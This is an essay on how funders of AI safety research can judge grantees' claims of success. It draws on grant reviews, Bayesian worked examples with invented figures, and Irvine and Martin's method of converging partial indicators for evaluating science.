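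AI Safety Camp, which puts newcomers into research teams for a few weeks, commissioned an outside assessment. Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* followed 101 past participants, 21 of whom first published on AI or AI safety after the camp. After the assessors removed people with earlier research experience, 8 participants (7.9% of the 101) had plausibly changed careers because of the camp. Four of the 24 people who replied to a survey called the camp pivotal. If those four were the only people whose careers it changed, the rate among all 249 participants was 1.6%.

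The assessors settled on a conversion rate of 5% to 10% and a cost of $12,000 to $30,000 per new researcher. This cost range leaves out the extremes, since 100 participants and the proposed budgets of $60,000 to $300,000 a year would give a cost of $6,000 to $60,000 at the same conversion rates. At a rate of 1.6%, the cost would be $37,500 to $187,500. AI Safety Camp quoted the $12,000 to $30,000 range in an appeal for donations.

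The assessors did not try to judge the quality of anyone's research. According to a note added to the assessment, both of Arb's directors had attended the camp, and they and the camp's organisers could comment before publication. The lead investigator worked independently, but the assessment presents one of those directors as a typical researcher produced by the camp.

More recent follow-up comes mostly from funders and grantees. In Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates* (2025), the blogger Scott Alexander published grantees' own reports with his comments. His two rounds of grants had cost about $3 million and covered many causes, including AI safety. Six of the first 24 grantees listed sent no update, though many people said his request had gone to their spam folders. Lobbying groups impressed him most, but he wondered whether lobbyists are just better than scientists at sounding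 successful. Many science grantees could point to papers, but he found it hard to tell whether the papers had changed anything. He had also overlooked for years a successful project that repeated eleven psychology studies.

Manifund, which gives individual experts budgets to hand out, reviewed its best AI safety grants in *Regranting in 2026*. In 2023 it gave $143,000 to Timaeus, a new research group that later merged into an organisation with a $160 million grant. Manifund values its early stake at $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million it has spent on all such grants. But a later grant shows only that another funder was persuaded, which doesn't mean the research worked. Manifund also selected the six "top hits" to appear in a fundraising appeal. To its credit, it linked to a list of every grant, so readers can look for the failures.

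Large funders sometimes repeat their grantees' figures as well. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* repeats a report from the training programme MATS that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. MATS admits only 4% to 7% of applicants, so many of its alumni might have found such jobs anyway.

### What a claim of success is worth

None of these sources shows how often comparable alignment programmes succeed, or how often successful and unsuccessful groups claim success, so a grants officer has to estimate both. The figures in the following example are invented.

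Suppose that 20% of comparable programmes succeed, and that a group claims success 90% of the time if its programme succeeded and 60% of the time if it didn't. Out of 100 programmes, 20 succeed, and 18 of their groups claim success. The other 80 fail, and 48 of their groups claim success. So 18 of the 66 claims of success (27%) are true. Of the 34 groups that report failure, 2 (6%) succeeded.

The same calculation is easier to extend if the officer uses odds, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

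$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \text{likelihood ratio}.$$

The odds of success start at 20 to 80, or 0.25. A claim of success has a likelihood ratio of 90/60, or 1.5, which raises the odds to 0.375 and the probability of success to 27%. Suppose an outside reviewer would give a favourable review 70% of the time if the programme succeeded and 30% of the time if it failed.

| What the officer learns | Likelihood ratio of the latest evidence | Chance that the programme succeeded |
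|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | – | 20% |
| The group admits failure | 0.25 | 6% |
| The group claims success | 1.5 | 27% |
| The group claims success, then the reviewer is favourable | 2.33 | 47% |
| The group claims success, then the reviewer is unfavourable | 0.43 | 14% |

Real reviewers may be less accurate than this. In the Italian comparison with later citations, an "excellent" rating had a likelihood ratio of about 1.9, which would raise the 27% to 42% instead of 47%. The 70% and 30% must also apply to groups that have claimed success. If the reviewer sees only the group's polished account of itself, the figure for failed programmes could be much higher than 30%.

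The base rate has a larger effect than either piece of evidence. If half of comparable programmes succeed, the claim raises the chance of success to 60% and the favourable review then raises it to 78%. Raising the base rate from 20% to 50% multiplies the odds by four, while the claim and the review together multiply them by 3.5. Two officers who read the same report and review can therefore reach different decisions just because they compare the programme with different ones.

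The example also gives a rough value for a review. Suppose another three years of funding would cost $1 million, and would bring $2.5 million of benefit if the programme has been succeeding and nothing otherwise. Renewal is then worthwhile if the chance of success is above 40%. With only the group's claim, the officer should refuse. A review has a 41% chance of being favourable, and renewal after a favourable review has an expected net benefit of about $167,000. The review is therefore worth up to about $68,000 to the foundation, far more than a few days of an expert's time would normally cost.

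A second favourable review would raise the chance that the programme succeeded from 47% to 67% if the reviewers worked independently. But if both rely on the same summary written by the group, they may both be persuaded by a misleading summary or put off by a badly written one. If there is an 80% chance that the summary leads the second reviewer to the first one's verdict, the second verdict is favourable 94% of the time when the programme succeeded and 86% of the time when it failed. The likelihood ratio is only 1.09, so the chance rises from 47% to 49%. The officer would learn more by giving the second reviewer the group's raw data, or a conversation with the person who ran the experiments.

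### When to trust an admission of failure

In the example, an admission of failure is much stronger evidence than a claim of success, because failed groups often claim success but successful groups seldom claim to have failed. A funder that punishes groups for admitting failure can easily make their reports less informative, as South Korea may have done by penalising failed projects. If failed groups claimed success 90% of the time, as successful groups do, the officer would estimate a 20% chance of success whatever the group wrote.

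An admission deserves extra weight if the group gives something up by making it. One Astral Codex Ten grantee found that his neuroscience project needed more work than the grant could cover, so he returned the money and moved on to something else. Similarly, MIRI postponed a fundraiser when it made its 2020 admission.

A damaging admission doesn't make the rest of a report reliable. In 2026 the founder of Coordinal Research, a start-up that tried to automate AI safety experiments, announced that it was winding down, and wrote that a friend could not work out how to use the product and that Coefficient Giving had turned down a $1 million budget. The founder had little to gain from inventing these details. But the founder, who was considering what to do next, also reported in the same post that a benchmark score had risen from 0.547 to 1.624, and listed new skills at length. A reader should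 treat those parts like any other self-assessment. The founder also blames slow funding decisions, which may be fair, but rejected applicants have an obvious reason to think so.

A group that wants money for a new direction can benefit from admitting that its old programme failed. Suppose that such a group would write off the old programme 80% of the time if it had failed and 40% of the time even if it had succeeded, perhaps because the new topic is easier to fund. The likelihood ratio of the admission is then 0.5 instead of 0.25, and the chance that the old programme succeeded falls to 11% instead of 6%. The admission is still evidence that the old programme failed, but it isn't evidence that the new plan is good. MIRI's pessimism about alignment research in 2024 may have been right, but it also helped to justify the institute's move into policy.

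The officer can check when the group first expressed its doubts. Doubts it reported last year, before anyone had proposed a new direction, are better evidence than doubts that first appear in the new application. Small admissions deserve less credit. The invented group that reported eight successes out of ten also reported two failures, but admitting them did the group no harm and made its other eight claims look more credible.

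### Ways to get a more honest report

A group could rank its own projects from best to worst, as authors did at ICML. This would take an afternoon and could add information to outside reviews. However, a ranking doesn't show whether the top project is good. If funding depends on the ranking, the group may put first whatever it most wants to continue. The funder can reduce this temptation by using the ranking only to choose what outsiders read, for example the top project and one drawn at random from the rest.

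**Dated forecasts** also take little effort. At the start of the grant, the group writes down which results it expects by which dates, with a probability for each. Someone else should score them, given the weaknesses in Open Philanthropy's process. The group may choose easy targets, and it takes many forecasts to detect overconfidence. Suppose a group gives ten results an 80% chance each and only six happen. A calibrated group would do that badly or worse about 12% of the time, so this is only weak evidence of overconfidence. With 30 such forecasts and 18 successes, that probability falls to about 1%.

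Forecasts should concern events that someone can check. The founder of Coordinal Research refused to invent estimates of how much the start-up would reduce the risk of catastrophe, and later concluded that refusing had probably been a mistake. Grantees will supply such numbers if a funder asks, but the numbers will be nearly worthless as evidence. FutureSearch's *AI Safety Grant Donor Forecasts* uses a stricter outcome for particular grants and counts adoption only by unaffiliated groups. Even then, it is hard to assign credit when a small grantee later receives a very large grant from someone else.

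**Tests run by others** provide better evidence where they are possible, as they were for sparse autoencoders. The group has to release its code or models, and someone has to spend weeks building a fair comparison. A funder could set aside part of each grant to pay for these tests. But outsiders can test only what can be shown on current systems, and they have even less to test in theoretical research like MIRI's. A group that knows the test in advance may also tune its work to pass it.

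**Letting both sides choose reviewers** could address complaints of bias like those made after the 2016 review of MIRI, for which the funder chose the reviewers. The group might name one reviewer and the foundation another, and those two could agree on a third. This takes longer and costs more, and each side may choose a friend. If the group does, the officer should expect praise from its reviewer and learn little from it. Criticism from that reviewer, or praise from a known sceptic, would be much more informative.

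The group could also send a written reply to the reviews, as Soares did in 2016. A reply takes a few days to write and can correct factual errors, but it gives an advantage to people who write well. Alexander found that applicants who wrote well usually turned out to be good bets, though he admitted this was a self-serving conclusion for a blogger. The reviewer should have a chance to answer, because otherwise the group has the last word.

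**Payment after results** removes most of the reason to exaggerate a plan. Arb Research calls such prizes "pull" mechanisms, in contrast to training and support that "push" people forward. If only 20% of programmes succeed, a group that spends $1 million needs a prize of at least $5 million to break even on average. It also has to cover its expenses until the prize arrives. Coordinal's founder was already spending $5,000 a month of personal savings while waiting for grant decisions. Few small groups could do that for years, and those that could would prefer research with quick, visible results. Somebody still has to judge whether the research succeeded, though with some hindsight. A smaller bonus on top of an ordinary grant would keep some of the incentive without bankrupting the groups that fail.

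### Secret work and the shortage of independent reviewers

Some groups can't publish their results because the work might help someone build dangerous technology or belongs to a company. In Astral Codex Ten, one group that set up a biosecurity centre thought its project had gone well but asked to keep the details private. An outside reader then has only the group's claim and, in the invented example, would stay at 27%.

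A funder can ask for a confidential review, as Open Philanthropy did for logical induction in 2016. The reviewers should be free to publish their verdict and say whether the group removed anything important. The group could also leave a sealed, dated copy of its results and predictions with a third party. This costs almost nothing and would later show what the group knew and when, but nobody could judge the work until someone opened the copy. If a group refuses both, the officer has no good reason to go above 27%.

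Reviewers who are independent of both the group and the funder are harder to find. Coordinal's founder describes non-profit AI safety as having "effectively one big funder". Most people who know the field well therefore either receive money from that funder or may want some later. Even Arb Research, which AI Safety Camp hired, has had a grant from it. Open Philanthropy's *Arb Research Shallow Review of AI Safety Research* records $5,000 for a survey of the field. The sum is too small to suggest bias, but it shows how closely connected the field is. Sempere left out five further grants, about a fifth of the money in the rounds he examined, because of perceived conflicts of interest. A commenter on EA Funds' announcement expected many future recipients to be friends or former colleagues of the people choosing them.

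Other specialised fields have the same problem. Alexander could not evaluate one of his biotechnology grants because the only adviser he trusted on the subject had started a competing company. In *Evaluating Big Science*, Irvine and Martin (1985) noted that nearly every physicist qualified to judge a large accelerator used either that machine or a rival. They also argued that peer review is worse at identifying declining groups than at choosing promising new ones, because a reviewer who recommends a cut may damage the career of someone they know. If that is right, a favourable review is weaker evidence when a group applies for renewal than when it first applies.

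A funder can enlarge its pool of reviewers by recruiting from neighbouring fields. UK AISI received more than 300 applications for one grant programme and had two public research funding bodies lead the assessment before it chose 20 projects. A statistician or security expert from outside the field can check whether an experiment supports its conclusion, but is less able to judge whether the result matters for alignment. The funder still needs alignment researchers to judge that, preferably ones who disagree about which approaches are promising.

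### Converging partial indicators

Irvine and Martin developed their method of "converging partial indicators" for fields where no single judgement was trustworthy. They compare similar institutions, such as two accelerators of about the same energy, on several measures. They call each measure partial because it reflects other things besides scientific progress, such as a laboratory's size or fame. They also interview many scientists in confidence. They consider the result fairly reliable if the measures agree, and ask experts to explain any clear disagreement. Martin (1996), in *The Use of Multiple Indicators in the Assessment of Basic Research*, adds that very highly cited papers help identify major discoveries, which total counts of publications and citations can hide.

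For their study of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, Irvine and Martin had 169 physicists rate the world's six main proton accelerators out of 10. They separated the ratings physicists gave their own facility from those outsiders gave it.

| Accelerator | Discoveries: own rating | Discoveries: others' rating | Precise measurement: own rating | Precise measurement: others' rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
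| Brookhaven AGS (US) | 9.5 | 9.0 | 7.1 | 7.2 |
| Fermilab (US) | 7.4 | 7.1 | 6.3 | 6.0 |
| CERN PS | 7.1 | 6.7 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| CERN ISR | 6.8 | 5.9 | 7.3 | 6.9 |
| CERN SPS | 5.9 | 5.6 | 8.2 | 8.2 |
| Serpukhov (USSR) | 3.8 | 2.6 | 4.3 | 3.5 |

Physicists rated their own facilities higher than others did. For discoveries, they did so at all six accelerators, by 0.6 points on average. For precise measurement, they did so at three of the six, and the average gap was about 0.2 points. Yet the accelerators ranked in exactly the same order in both sets of ratings for discoveries, and in almost the same order for measurement.

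Irvine and Martin describe the gap as significant only at Serpukhov, but their margins of error seem to contradict this. If the margins are standard errors, Brookhaven's gap of 0.5 for discoveries is about 3.5 standard errors, compared with about 2.4 for Serpukhov's gap of 1.2. These figures are approximate because the published ones are rounded. The gaps are still small compared with the 6.4 points between the best and worst accelerators in the others' ratings.

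An alignment funder shouldn't expect self-ratings to be this accurate. The accelerators had been running for years, and physicists everywhere knew which discoveries each had made. A research group reporting on its first three years has no such shared record to keep its claims realistic.

The citation data matched the physicists' ratings once Irvine and Martin used the right measure for each question. From 1965 to 1968, Brookhaven's AGS produced 12 papers with at least 30 citations in a single year, while CERN's PS produced one. This fits the AGS's higher rating for discoveries. The PS published more papers and later overtook the AGS in total citations, which fits its higher rating for precise measurement. Anyone using a single measure would have judged one accelerator better overall and missed that they had different strengths.

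Agreement between measures is weaker evidence when they share a source. A group that publishes more will also tend to collect more citations, and referees influence both. Martin accepts that the measures overlap but rightly replies that they don't all measure the same thing. The overlap still matters, for the same reason that a second reviewer who reads the same summary adds little. The two citation measures in the Abt Associates study, for instance, agreed closely with each other but had no clear link to experts' ratings. Martin argues more convincingly that a group can inflate one measure fairly easily, but that it is hard to inflate several different ones without also improving the research.

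The method takes a lot of time and effort. Martin recalls interviewing about 200 physicists in a dozen countries, and a threat of legal action delayed the first main paper from the wider project until 1983. Even specialists in research evaluation rarely do this much. Of 121 studies that Martin checked in the field's main journal, 81 used only one or two measures.

To judge an interpretability team, an alignment funder could compare it with another team of similar size on an outside test, on how widely unaffiliated researchers use its work, and on the accuracy of its past forecasts. The funder could also interview perhaps a dozen users and rivals in confidence. Each measure should come from a different source, unlike the measures that made sparse autoencoders look successful in 2024, which came from their developers. A theoretical group like MIRI may have no similar group to be compared with,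 so the funder would have to rely more on interviews and forecasts.
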